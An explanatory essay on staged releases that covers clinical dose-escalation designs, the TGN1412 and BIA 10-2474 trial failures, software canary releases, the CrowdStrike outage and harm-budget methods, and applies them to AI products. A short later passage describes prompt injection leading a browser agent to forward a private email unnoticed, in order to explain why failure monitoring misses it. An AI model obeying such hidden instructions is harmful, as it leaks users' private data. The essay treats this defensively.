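Under the 3+3 rule, the choice of the next dose depends only on results from patients at the current dose. The continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley and colleagues introduced in 1990, uses results from everyone treated so far. The doctors begin with an assumed curve that relates dose to the chance of toxicity, and they update it as results come in. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target, though trials usually forbid skipping dose levels.

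Here is a much simplified example with a target of 30%. Suppose a new drug may be mild, medium or harsh, and the doctors initially think each is equally likely.

| Chance of a dose-limiting toxicity | Dose A | Dose B | Dose C | Dose D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild drug | 2% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Medium drug | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Harsh drug | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

None of the three patients on dose A has a toxicity, but then one of three on dose B does. By Bayes' theorem, the probability is now 49% that the drug is harsh, 32% that it is medium and 19% that it is mild. The average risk, weighted by these probabilities, is 19% at dose B and 36% at dose C. Since 36% is closer to the target, the method selects C as the next dose, despite the toxicity at B.

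Many doctors would object to that. Escalation with overdose control, which Babb and colleagues published in 1998, instead treats an overdose as a worse mistake than an equally large underdose. It limits the probability that the next dose exceeds the maximum tolerated dose, commonly to 25%. Dose C is too high if the drug is harsh, which has a probability of 49%, so the next patients stay on B. If three more patients take dose B without a toxicity, the probability falls to 30%. The 3+3 rule and continual reassessment would then allow dose C, but overdose control would not, because 30% is still above the limit.

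The Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN, needs no curve. Liu and Yuan (2015) compare the observed toxicity rate at the current dose with two fixed boundaries. The doctors choose a target φ, a rate φ₁ that would be clearly too low and a rate φ₂ that would be clearly too high. By default φ₁ is 60% of the target and φ₂ is 140% of it. The lower boundary is the observed rate at which φ₁ and φ account for the data equally well:

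ln[(1 − φ₁)/(1 − φ)] / ln[φ(1 − φ₁)/(φ₁(1 − φ))]

Replacing φ₁ with φ and φ with φ₂ gives the upper boundary. For a target of 30%, the boundaries are 23.6% and 35.9%. The number of patients cancels out of the equation, so the same boundaries apply to a group of any size.

| Patients treated at this dose | Raise the dose if toxicities number | Keep the dose if they number | Lower the dose if they number |
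|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 or more |
| 6 | 0–1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| 9 | 0–2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| 12 | 0–2 | 3–4 | 5 or more |

If two of six patients have toxicities, a 3+3 trial stops for good. A BOIN trial treats more people at the same dose and can move down and up again later. It can therefore recover from a group that has unusually many toxicities by chance, which the standard 3+3 can't.

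Simulations generally favour the newer designs. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* tested accelerated designs with several step sizes, such as doubling followed by increases of 50%, and reached the conclusion in its title. Real trials are harder to compare because nobody knows the true toxicity rates. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* examined 84 first-in-human trials of drugs that act on a specific molecular target. The 3+3 design was used in 49% of them, accelerated titration in 42% and a version of continual reassessment in 7%. The median numbers of dose levels were 6, 8 and 10, respectively. This may mean that the newer designs explore more thoroughly, or only that their users started at lower doses.

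Doctors have been slow to move away from the 3+3 design. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* reports that 74% of trials from 2020 to 2022 used it, down from 88% in an earlier review. About 48% of the trials never reached a maximum tolerated dose, and only 2.3% found that it was below their lowest dose, so starting doses in cancer trials seem to err heavily on the low side. Penel and Kramar suggest that simple schemes survive because patients and ethics committees can understand them, whereas model-based designs require someone to collect and analyse data in real time.

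### Two trials that went badly wrong

TGN1412 was an immune-stimulating antibody that its developer hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) examines the trial protocol. The protocol set four doses: 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, making the steps fivefold, fourfold and 2.5-fold. Eight healthy volunteers would take part at each dose, six on the drug and two on a placebo, and the next group would start at least 14 days later.

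On 13 March 2006, the first volunteer's infusion started at 8:00 and the sixth infusion of the drug started at 9:00. Symptoms appeared within one to two hours of an infusion. *Living in LALA land?* recounts that by midnight all six men who had received the drug needed intensive care, and that some suffered permanent injury.

The shrinking steps and the 14-day wait made no difference, because the lowest dose was already far too strong. The developer had set it at a fraction of the dose that animal tests suggested would be harmless. *TGN1412*, a review of the drug's history, calls that method "dangerously wrong" in this case. The volunteers' infusions started 12 minutes apart on average. If the doctors had watched the first man for three hours before dosing the next, there would probably have been one casualty instead of six.

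The statisticians call such a wait a "proper interval", long enough for problems to emerge before the next person is treated. They found no compelling reason to treat the volunteers together apart from speed, cost, convenience and less variable measurements. They also considered how much evidence the extra casualties had added. All six men on the drug fell ill and neither of the two on the placebo did, yet the p-value from a standard significance test is as high as 0.036. Doctors could blame the drug without the test, because they knew that a placebo almost never causes such a reaction, and the timing fitted the drug. When a harm is this severe and unusual, the first case is reason enough to stop, and five more add very little evidence.

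The trial of BIA 10-2474, an experimental painkiller, got much further before anyone was harmed. In 2015, volunteers in Rennes, France, took single doses that rose from 0.25 to 100 milligrams. Further groups took the drug every day for ten days, at 2.5, 5, 10 and then 20 milligrams. There were no serious reactions in either stage. In January 2016, six people began taking 50 milligrams a day. On the evening of the fifth day, one of them went to hospital in a serious condition and later died. The other five took their sixth dose at eight the next morning, before the results of the first patient's brain scan were in. Four of them also developed neurological symptoms.

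The ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), written by independent experts for the French medicines agency, criticises the size of the last step. The daily dose had doubled each time up to 20 milligrams, then rose 2.5-fold to 50, although common sense called for smaller steps at higher doses. The experts think this probably contributed significantly to the accident. The plan also let the 50-milligram group start when blood measurements were available only from the 10-milligram group, so the doctors couldn't adjust the dose if the drug was building up faster than expected. About 5 milligrams already blocked the drug's target almost completely, so most of the later escalation could add risk but hardly any benefit.

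The earlier results must have looked reassuring, because a single dose of 100 milligrams had caused no serious harm, and neither had 20 milligrams a day for ten days (200 milligrams in total). The first casualty had taken 250 milligrams in five days. The experts suspect that the drug accumulated in the brain to some threshold. Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016), in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably*, also describe a threshold effect, with no serious events at 20 milligrams a day and harm to five of the six people on 50 milligrams a day. Because the change between those doses was so sharp, it is hard to know whether a step to 30 milligrams would have given a warning or only delayed the accident.

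Dosing one volunteer first protects the others only if they wait long enough for any harm to appear. Harm took hours to appear with TGN1412 and at least five days with BIA 10-2474. In the Rennes trial of BIA 10-2474, if one person had started a day before the others, the others would already have taken four doses of 50 milligrams by the time that person fell ill.

### What regulators ask for now

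After the TGN1412 trial, a British expert group under Gordon Duff recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to one person and then waiting, as Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported. European guidance followed in 2007, but its advice on step size was little more than to be cautious in light of the animal studies. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), a revision of that guidance that took effect in February 2018, is much more specific.

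Healthy volunteers should start on a dose expected to keep exposure below the level at which the drug has its intended effect, unless the company running the trial has a robust reason to go higher. The company can calculate this starting dose from the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect, as well as from the dose that did not harm animals, and it then generally applies a further safety factor. It must also set a maximum exposure in advance, which for healthy volunteers should normally stay within the range that produces the intended effect. Under that rule, the Rennes trial would have needed a special justification to go far beyond 5 milligrams once human data were available.

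The guideline sets no universal limit on the size of a step. Each company has to state and justify its own maximum increase. Steps should be smaller where the effect rises steeply with the dose, and the company should consider smaller ones late in the trial if the amount of drug in the blood may grow faster than the dose. Step size should also depend on whether doctors can spot a problem before it becomes serious or irreversible. Two drugs with the same toxicity curve may therefore need different steps if doctors can detect early signs of harm with only one of them.

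In every group, one person should normally take the drug before the rest, including in trials with repeated doses. The next group may not start until the company has reviewed the previous group's safety data. Dosing stops if the drug may have caused one serious reaction, or two severe but less serious reactions in the same group. The Rennes protocol had required severe intolerance in four of the eight volunteers before dosing stopped. A company may lengthen a review if it has planned for that possibility, but it needs formal approval to shorten one.

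The US FDA now questions whether cancer researchers should aim for the maximum tolerated dose. Many newer cancer drugs act on a specific molecular target, and a lower dose may work just as well with fewer side effects. Patients often take these drugs for months or years, so even mild diarrhoea can eventually make them stop taking them. The FDA's final guidance of August 2024 recommends randomly assigning patients to several doses and comparing benefits and harms before approval, when a poorly chosen dose would affect fewer people. The guidance is not binding and does not cover starting doses. Its argument is relevant to any staged release that stops only when something goes wrong, because the highest level people can tolerate may be well above the level that is useful.

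### Whether an AI system has a dose

Most phase I trials assume that a higher dose is at least as toxic as a lower one. This assumption can fail even in medicine. The Royal Statistical Society warns that a low dose of a biological drug may have different or even stronger effects than a higher one.

The methods depend on this assumption to different degrees. Percentage steps require a numerical scale. Continual reassessment and overdose control, in their usual forms, also require a plausible curve relating dose to harm. The 3+3 and BOIN rules need only a ranking of doses from less to more harmful. Stopping rules and a wait between dosing one person and the next work without a ranking.

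AI permissions can sometimes be ranked by how many ways they give a system to do damage. A browser agent that can fill in forms ranks above one that can only read pages, and an agent that can also submit those forms without asking ranks higher still. But no one can say that the third agent is twice as strong as the second. The ranking also reflects the harm that could happen, which may differ from the harm that does happen. If users approve hundreds of requests a day without reading them, removing the approval step may add less risk than a developer would expect.

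AI systems are harder to rank by potential harm than drug doses are. A more capable model probably has more potential for harm if it is used to help with cyberattacks. But it can be less vulnerable to prompt injection, because it may be better at recognising a hidden instruction. A developer would need to rank models separately for each harm and check each ranking by testing.

The group sizes used in cancer trials don't suit AI releases either. Cancer doctors look for reactions that affect a fifth or a third of patients, so they can learn something from three or six people. At the made-up rate of one successful attack in 89,000 tasks, a group of three tasks would almost never include an attack, so a rule based on such groups would nearly always allow the next step. The rule could still be useful for tracking near misses, if they are common enough.

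The wait between participants is the easiest part of a dose-escalation trial to copy. Suppose a company gives a thousand users a new permission on the same morning, and harm takes a week to appear and be recognised. All thousand will have used the permission for a week before anyone can react. If ten users start first and the rest wait a week, only those ten are at risk during that week. Such a small group would reveal only common faults, but those are the faults that would otherwise affect most of the thousand at once.

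## How software teams widen a release

Software teams also release to a few users first and then wait, but their waits can be much shorter. A busy website handles thousands of requests a minute and logs most failures immediately, so ten minutes of use can provide more observations than a dose-escalation trial collects in a year. Teams can therefore widen a release quickly if their measurements can detect the faults that worry them.

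### A canary release from start to finish

An online shop with a million regular customers might release a new checkout page in steps. The team picks 10,000 customers at random as the canary and gives them the new page. Another random 10,000 keep the old page as the control group. Software counts failed payments and slow pages in each group. If payments fail on the first day for 40 canary customers but only 10 control customers, the team returns the canary to the old page and looks for the fault. If the counts are similar, the team gives the new page to 5% of customers, waits again, and carries on until everyone has it.

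The team needs a control group because payments also fail for reasons unrelated to the page, such as a bank fault or a rush of weekend shoppers. Such problems affect both groups alike. Google advises against simply comparing a service before and after a change, because measurements vary a lot over time. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to an open-source release tool, recommends a control group of the same size that runs the old version and starts at the same time. A server that has just started may be slower than one that has run for weeks, and without fresh control servers a team might blame the new code for the difference.

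In Google's experience, most incidents start with a new software version or a configuration change. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that affect users.

### Published schedules

Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes a seven-day schedule that developers can choose for an app update. The schedule applies to a random sample of the users who have automatic updates on. The last two columns below are calculated from Apple's percentages, assuming everyone who gets the update keeps using it at the same rate.

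| Day | Share of users | Expansion ratio | Cumulative multiple k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | – | – |
| 2 | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5% | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 10% | 2 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 20% | 2 | 1.11 |
| 6 | 50% | 2.5 | 1.32 |
| 7 | 100% | 2 | 1.14 |

These are moderate steps, but the last stage has no end. The first full week after the schedule finishes adds 3.7 times as much exposure as all seven days of the phased release. The schedule has hold times but no gate, so the update spreads every day unless the developer pauses it, which it can do for up to 30 days in total.

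Microsoft releases products such as Office on a schedule with gates. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes four groups of users, called rings, and what a team should look for in each.

| Ring | Users | Length of stage | Size of change to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | About 10% |
| Other employees who use the product | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | About 10% |
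| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | 1–3% |
| General public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | About 0.5% |

The changes are relative, so a 10% change could mean that the crash rate rises from 1% to 1.1%. Within each ring, Microsoft randomly gives some users the new version and compares them with the rest. The ring of outside volunteers is normally hundreds of times larger than the rings before it, so for rare faults, the decision to expand to that ring relies mainly on prior confidence in the software.

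Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS (2021), describes a release that spreads across geographical regions. Its sample schedule goes from one quiet region to one busy region, then to three regions at once, then up to twelve, and then the rest. Starting in a quiet region limits the damage from an obvious fault. The busy region then makes it very likely that customers will use every part of the new code. Each step begins on a single server or similarly small unit, which typically handles at most 10% of local requests.

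AWS typically waits at least an hour after each of these small starts, at least 12 hours after the first region, and at least two to four hours after each later wave. It can also require a minimum amount of use before continuing, such as 100 requests of a particular type, because very few may arrive in an hour at night. The release takes four or five working days.

AWS shortens its waits as the release grows, whereas Microsoft lengthens its own. AWS is mainly looking for failures and slowdowns, and each successful wave makes a serious problem less likely. Microsoft uses its later rings to look for much smaller effects, some of which take time to appear. For example, measuring how many users return after a week typically requires a two-week stage.

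At Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, a change goes first to two canary regions, which host some of Microsoft's own services and a few invited customers. A pilot phase adds more kinds of hardware, and the release then spreads to more and more regions. As del Amo Casado explains in *Advancing safe deployment practices*, the waits between stages are long enough to include different kinds of use, since office workers may come online in the morning and gamers in the evening. Central policy sets the pace, so developers can't speed up a change even if they are confident in it.

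Google's workbook sets no standard schedule. It says the length of a canary should suit how often the team releases, because a team with a new version every day can't spend a week testing each one. It also gives a rule for running canaries continuously. If a service has a target of 99.9% successful requests and normally achieves 99.95%, it can send 0.05% of its traffic to canaries and still meet the target, even if all of those requests fail.

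### How many users a canary needs

Suppose the new checkout page raises the share of customers with a failed payment from 0.1% to 0.2%. Xia and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group:

n = 16σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the change to detect and σ² is the variance, a measure of how much results differ between users. This sample size gives about an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For a yes-or-no result with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). That is about 0.001 in the control group and 0.002 in the canary, so the average is 0.0015. The team needs 16 × 0.0015 / 0.001², or about 24,000 customers in each group. It would expect about 24 customers with failed payments in the control group and 48 in the canary.

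A 1% canary is therefore large enough only if the shop has at least 2.4 million customers. With a million customers, the canary contains 10,000, and the team would expect 20 failures instead of the usual 10. It would miss the doubling more than half the time. The team could start with 2.4% of customers instead, or accept that the first stage will reliably catch only bigger faults.

Detecting a rise of one in a million in the failure rate, from 0.1% to 0.1001%, would take about 16 billion people in each group, roughly twice the world's population. This is because n is inversely proportional to the square of Δ. The team needs far fewer users if the fault produces an error message that never appears otherwise, since it can then tell the fault apart from ordinary failures. By the rule of three, a canary of 3 million users would have a 95% chance of including at least one case, though that is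 still 1% of a product with 300 million users.

Xia and colleagues checked their advice against hundreds of Office releases. In the two inner rings, 35% of releases significantly changed a measure such as the crash rate. Of these, 79% did so within three days and the rest within seven. The researchers estimate that a second week would have revealed a change in only another 3% of releases, because it would have added about 20% more users. In the two outer rings, about 30% of releases changed such a measure, usually by less than 10%. The inner rings were too small to detect changes of that size reliably, however long they ran.

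Some of these changes were probably false alarms. The researchers used a 1% significance threshold for each measure, so with 20 independent measures, 18% of harmless releases would show at least one significant change.

### Checking the results early

A standard significance test limits false alarms to 5% only if the team looks at the results once, at a time it chose in advance. People running a canary want to watch continuously and stop as soon as they see harm, but each additional look raises the chance that they will mistake random variation for a fault.

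In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, a 2022 study at Netflix, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian simulated 100 releases in which the canary and control were identical. They tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. One standard test gave false alarms in 64 of the releases, and another in 57. A team that got this many false alarms would probably start ignoring them.

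Their solution is a sequential test, which accounts for any number of checks on the results. For a measure such as the delay before a film starts, the software plots the estimated share of delays that fall below each value in each group, and draws a band of uncertainty around each curve. The bands are wide enough that both true curves will probably stay inside them for the whole test. If the bands separate at any point, the software raises an alarm. In the same 100 simulations, this test gave no false alarms.

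With a few thousand observations, Netflix's formula, which allows for repeated looks at the data, gives bands about twice as wide as those from a comparable method designed for a single look. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the sequential test needs roughly four times as much data to detect the same difference. The test is still worthwhile because it detects severe faults quickly. In one real canary, it took 11 seconds to detect that fewer films were starting successfully. In another, it took 65 seconds to detect longer delays. Lindon and colleagues say that the previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

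The Netflix method also has a rule for ending a canary that looks safe. The developer chooses the largest difference that would not matter, and the test ends when the developer can be confident enough from the data that any real difference is smaller. This is a better basis for widening the release than the absence of an alarm, because a tiny canary may raise no alarm simply for lack of data. But by the same formula, showing that the two curves differ by no more than one percentage point anywhere could take up to about 1.3 million observations from each group.

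### Why each stage can be a multiple of the last

A team usually doesn't know how common a fault will be, so it can't know which stage will reveal it. Expanding by a fixed ratio at each stage limits how many more users than necessary receive the release before the team finds the fault. If a fault needs 24,000 users to show up and the stages contain 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000, the team finds it at 40,000, which is less than twice as many as necessary. With tenfold steps, it would find it at 100,000. For any fault that first shows up after the first stage, the number of users reached is always less than the number needed multiplied by the ratio. Smaller ratios take longer, since going from 1% to everyone takes seven doublings but only two tenfold steps.

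The early stages prevent most of the damage from common faults. Later stages add little information about these faults, which would already have shown up. They help detect smaller effects, but doubling both the treatment and control groups reduces the smallest detectable change by only 29%. The final step from 50% to 100% ends the comparison because it leaves no control group.

Quick rollback makes the larger steps tolerable. AWS's software reverses a bad release automatically, often before the engineer on duty has responded to the alarm. Some AWS teams install a new version on 5% of their servers at a time, but restore the old one on 33% at a time. A fault that appears late in the release may still affect many people, but usually only for a short time.

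The argument for a constant ratio assumes that a fault affects about the same share of users at every stage, so it fails for problems that begin only above a certain level of use, such as an overload.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike makes software that looks for signs of an attack on its customers' computers. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) recounts that the company sent new detection rules to Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The rules made Windows crash, and the company withdrew them 78 minutes after release. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

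One of the new rules checked a 21st piece of information, but the software on the computers supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing item caused the crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier rules of this type never triggered the fault because they accepted any value in the 21st position. The company had released four of them in March and April without trouble, and it cited that record among its reasons for releasing the new ones. None of the four had used the faulty part of the code, so their success was no evidence that it worked.

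CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company didn't stage its detection rules, because it treated them as data and wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. Azure and AWS also stage configuration changes, because a small change in settings can trigger a fault that has been in the code for months.

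Withdrawing the rules protected computers that had not yet received them but did not repair those that had crashed. GeekWire reported that the fix was to start each machine in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. The number of computers connected to CrowdStrike did not return to about 99% of its previous level until 29 July, ten days after the update.

A canary release to a few dozen test computers would have caught this fault, because they would have crashed almost at once. A first stage of 1% would have been larger than necessary and left about 85,000 of the 8.5 million machines needing repair. When a fault is this common and this hard to undo, the best first stage is very small, and the wait before the next stage can be just minutes. Staging would therefore have only slightly delayed the defence against a new attack.

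CrowdStrike has since started testing its detection rules on a canary group, then releasing them to a series of larger groups with a wait after each. It can roll back a rule if problems appear, and customers can choose when and where to install updates. CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO* reports that within a year the company had also added a feature that detects repeated crashes and automatically puts the computer into safe mode.

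### What a canary needs in order to work

A canary can reveal a fault only if the team measures something that the fault changes. In 2017, Microsoft tested a new default view in Word for Android, and most outside volunteers who commented on it liked it. Xia and colleagues report that engagement rose only among people who had created or edited a document, about 30% of the group, and fell among those who only read documents. In addition, 13% more users switched to another view within five seconds of opening a file. The team redesigned the feature, which it might not have done had it looked only at crashes and comments.

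A successful prompt injection would be harder to notice. If a hidden instruction makes a browser agent forward a private email, the agent may do so quickly and without an error, so the system records a successful task. Monitoring a canary release for failures and slow responses would not detect the attack, even with millions of users. The team would need another method, such as a program that checks whether each action matches the user's request.

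Signs of a fault also have to appear before the next step. Many AWS teams avoid releases on Fridays and in the late afternoon, because some problems take hours to show up and engineers respond more slowly at night and at weekends. On Apple's schedule, a fault that takes a month to appear would reach everyone who has automatic updates turned on before anyone noticed it.

Random assignment makes the canary and control groups comparable, but it doesn't make either group typical of future users. If Microsoft randomly splits a ring of employees in half, it can measure a release's effect on employees, but the public may use the product differently. The two groups can also affect each other. Google warns that the groups often share databases and networks, so a bad canary may slow down the control group and hide the difference between them. Google therefore recommends checking both groups against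 fixed standards as well as against each other.

The team has to know that rollback works before needing it. A new version may save data in a format the old version can't read, so restoring the old version could cause a second failure. AWS tests for this by running the two versions side by side before release. One sample checklist for its reviewers also includes the question of whether the team can roll back the change without problems.

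## Calculating the next step from a fixed allowance of harm

When a company cannot expect to avoid every incident, as with prompt injection in a browser extension, it can set a harm budget, which is the total harm that a release may cause across all its stages. It then keeps each stage small enough that the total harm will probably stay within the budget.

*Balance Risk and Reward*, the conference version of Li, Mao and Bojinov's 2023 paper on phased releases, gives the most explicit published method for calculating the next step from a fixed allowance of harm. As in a canary release, each stage compares users who have a new feature with a random control group on some measure, such as revenue. The harm to a user is the amount by which the feature lowers that measure.

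Before the release, the company chooses the budget, B, and the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ. The method then calculates the largest group that may get the feature in the next stage, up to half of the available users, the size at which the comparison is most precise.

### Dividing the risk among the stages

Let Δₜ be a limit on the chance that stage t takes the total harm over the budget, given the results so far and assuming that the budget has lasted until then. To be within budget after stage t, a release must have been within it before and must then get through stage t. Each stage therefore multiplies the chance of staying within budget by at least 1 − Δₜ, and over T stages:

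P(total harm stays within B) ≥ (1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂) … (1 − Δ_T)

A company that accepts a 5% chance of an overrun across ten stages can allow about 0.51% at each, if it multiplies together the chances of avoiding an overrun at each stage. Li and colleagues present this method as less conservative than adding up the risks, which would allow 0.50% per stage. The difference is negligible for small tolerances.

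The theorem lets the company choose each Δₜ just before the stage begins, without deciding the number of stages in advance, as long as the product stays at or above 1 − δ. It holds for any distribution of harm, but calculating the risk of each stage requires a model.

### From the budget to a number of users

The main version of the method assumes that outcomes follow a normal distribution. The company starts with a prior for the average outcome under each version and updates both as results come in. Let H be the estimated harm so far, h the estimated average harm per user, and s(m) the standard deviation of the total harm once m more users have had the feature. The next stage is the largest m for which

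H + hm + z·s(m) ≤ B

Here z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a probability of Δₜ in the tail, which is 2.57 for 0.51%. The uncertainty has four parts:

s(m)² = m²v₁ + mσ₁² + (M + m)²v₀ + (M + m)σ₀²

M is the number of users who have already had the feature. σ₁² and σ₀² measure how much outcomes vary between users under the new and old versions, and v₁ and v₀ measure the remaining uncertainty about the two averages. After n users, 1/v equals 1/(prior variance) + n/σ², so v shrinks as n grows. The calculation includes the old version because nobody can observe how users with the feature would have fared without it.

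Li and colleagues tested the method with 500 new users at each of ten stages, a budget of 500 units of harm and a variance of 10 between users. Their prior about the feature was almost uninformative, with a variance of 100 for each average, so a harm of 14 units per user was quite plausible. The table shows the formula's results for these settings with a tolerance of 5%, assuming for simplicity that the observed averages always match the true ones.

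| Stage | Users allowed if the feature is harmless | Users allowed if it does one unit of harm per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 206 | 140 |
| 3 | 250 | 138 |
| 4 | 250 | 35 |
| 5 | 250 | 9 |
| 6 | 250 | 3 |

Data from the first 13 users reduces uncertainty so much that a harmless feature can be released to almost 16 times as many users in the second stage. Confidence bootstrapping would justify a step that large only with strong prior confidence. Here the budget tolerates some harm, and every user provides a measurement, which is much more informative than the absence of rare incidents.

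Even the harmful feature goes to more than ten times as many users in the second stage as in the first, because the company now knows that the harm is about one unit, not 14. The steps then shrink as the company uses up its allowance. After 338 users, the release has almost stopped, with 162 units unused. The company has to hold these back because it can only estimate how much harm it has already done.

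The prior largely determines the size of the first step. If the prior's variance were 1 instead of 100, the first stage could include 132 users instead of 13.

### How well it worked in tests

Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases for each of several kinds of outcome, with a feature that did one unit of harm per user. (The paper gives the effect as a benefit for two of these, apparently by mistake.) With normally distributed outcomes, 1.22% of releases went over budget, below the 5% tolerance. The figure was 1.52% when each user's outcomes under the two versions were correlated, 1.30% for yes-or-no outcomes and 1.24% for a distribution with more extreme values. The method was therefore more cautious than necessary, probably in part because releases stop with some of the budget unused.

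The method failed when the harm per user rose by one unit at every stage, and 18.28% of releases went over budget. If the first stage does no harm, the formula allows 206 users in the second stage and about 101 in the third. The average harm per user before the third stage is just under one unit, so the method predicts about 95 units of harm to those 101 users. The true figure is 202, which brings the total to 408, close enough to the limit that ordinary variation puts many releases over it. Harm per user could rise this way if attackers arrive only once a product is popular.

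A feature may also improve during a release as engineers fix it. In one scenario, the feature did two units of harm per user at first, improved by half a unit per stage, and became beneficial in the sixth stage. With a small budget and a low tolerance, some releases never reached half of the users. Limiting the first five stages to 400 of the 500 units led to faster growth overall, because more of the budget was left when the feature became worth expanding.

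The researchers also compared their method with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn. Individual data were private, so they simulated users from the averages and variances at each stage. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen the steps without a specific budget, but their schedule roughly matched the method's for a budget of 1,500, a tolerance of 1% and only 400 units available in the early stages. Li and colleagues suggest that one could infer a team's implicit budget this way. The match is weak evidence for the method, because the researchers could adjust several settings and because the new version did at least as well as the old one at every stage, so the release never tested the budget limit.

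### LinkedIn's earlier rule

LinkedIn already had a numerical rule for step sizes. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) reported that the company ran more than 5,000 experiments a year and that its staff used over 300 different sequences of steps in 2015. The average experiment took four steps of about six days each.

The speed, quality and risk rule multiplies three numbers: the relative size of the feature's effect, the share of traffic it affects, and the share of users who would have it after the next step. The product must stay below a tolerance chosen by the people responsible for the affected measure. The next step is the largest that meets this limit, out of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users. Suppose a feature cuts sign-ups by 4% on pages with a fifth of the traffic. Giving it to 10% of users would cut total sign-ups by 0.08%, and giving it to 25% would cut them by 0.2%. With a tolerance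 of 0.1%, the rule would allow the step to 10% but not the step to 25%.

The tolerance limits the harm per day, and the rule keeps no running total, so a harmful feature could stay just under the limit for weeks. A shared budget would prevent this. Xu and colleagues did recognize that long, small stages can be expensive. A 1% fall in revenue costs more over two weeks at 10% of users than over two days at 50%, and only the larger stage is likely to reveal the fall.

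The rule also favours speed to a degree that would be reckless for severe harms. LinkedIn accepted up to a 20% chance of widening a release that was too risky, but only a 1% chance of holding back one that was safe enough, because it could identify bad experiments quickly. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, the rule recommends widening the release. When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments, 71% reached half of the users, in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. The replay did not measure how much harm the faster releases would have caused.

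*Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) applies a risk budget to the related decision of when to replace one version of a system with the next. The budget limits the expected number of updates that make the system worse. Clear improvements can follow one another quickly, while uncertain ones need either a longer wait or more of the budget. Dividing the budget by ten lengthens the waits, but by less than a factor of ten. However, each update replaces the old version for everyone at once, and a slightly worse version uses as much of the budget as a disastrous one.

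*BACC* (2026) describes a controller for cloud computing that accepts less risk as its budget runs down but does not guarantee that the budget will last. For AI agents that modify themselves, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting changes into risk tiers before testing them. The tier determines how large the canary must be and how long it must run.

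### A budget for incidents in an AI product

The theorem applies to any harm that can be added up, including a count of incidents. Suppose Anthropic had been willing to accept a total of 100 successful attacks on users of its browser extension, with a 0.51% chance of exceeding that total at each stage. The table shows how large the next stage could be after 300,000 tasks, if the company started with no opinion about the attack rate and attacks occurred independently.

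| Successful attacks so far | Largest next stage | Multiple of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 million tasks | 18.6 |
| 3 | 2.6 million tasks | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.2 million tasks | 4.0 |
| 30 | 0.4 million tasks | 1.3 |

Three attacks roughly halve the next step, but a single attack would have destroyed the prior confidence that confidence bootstrapping depends on. If the company had insisted on no attacks at all, the same calculation would have allowed only about 1,500 more tasks after a clean record.

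This works only if the company can count the attacks. If it detected only half of them, the true total could reach 200 before the budget appeared to run out.

### Who sets the budget

LinkedIn was mostly risking its own revenue and its users' engagement, but a company that sets a budget for fraud or injury is deciding how much harm other people may suffer, and it profits from a larger budget. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk. Regulators do this in other industries. British regulators, for example, treat a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

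A limit on harm per plant is a rate, so the total harm it permits grows with the number of plants. A harm budget caps the total, and a release uses it up as it expands. If a regulator set only a rate, the company would still decide how fast to widen access.

In practice, AI companies seem to have neither. Koessler and colleagues found no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that companies would accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the industry mostly uses capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Such a threshold can help a company decide whether to release a model, but it can't be used to calculate how many people should get it first.

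Koessler and colleagues still recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable and a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Both objections also apply to harm budgets, but they are weaker for common harms, because a few weeks of use will expose a bad estimate.

### Whether different harms can share a budget

To put deaths and fraud into one budget, a company needs to measure both in the same unit, such as dollars. If it counts a death as $10 million and sets a budget of $20 million, a release that causes no fraud could cause two deaths and stay within budget. *CENTRY* (2026), which divides an AI system's risk budget among its data, hardware and models, acknowledges the same weakness, since unused budget in one part can offset an excess in another.

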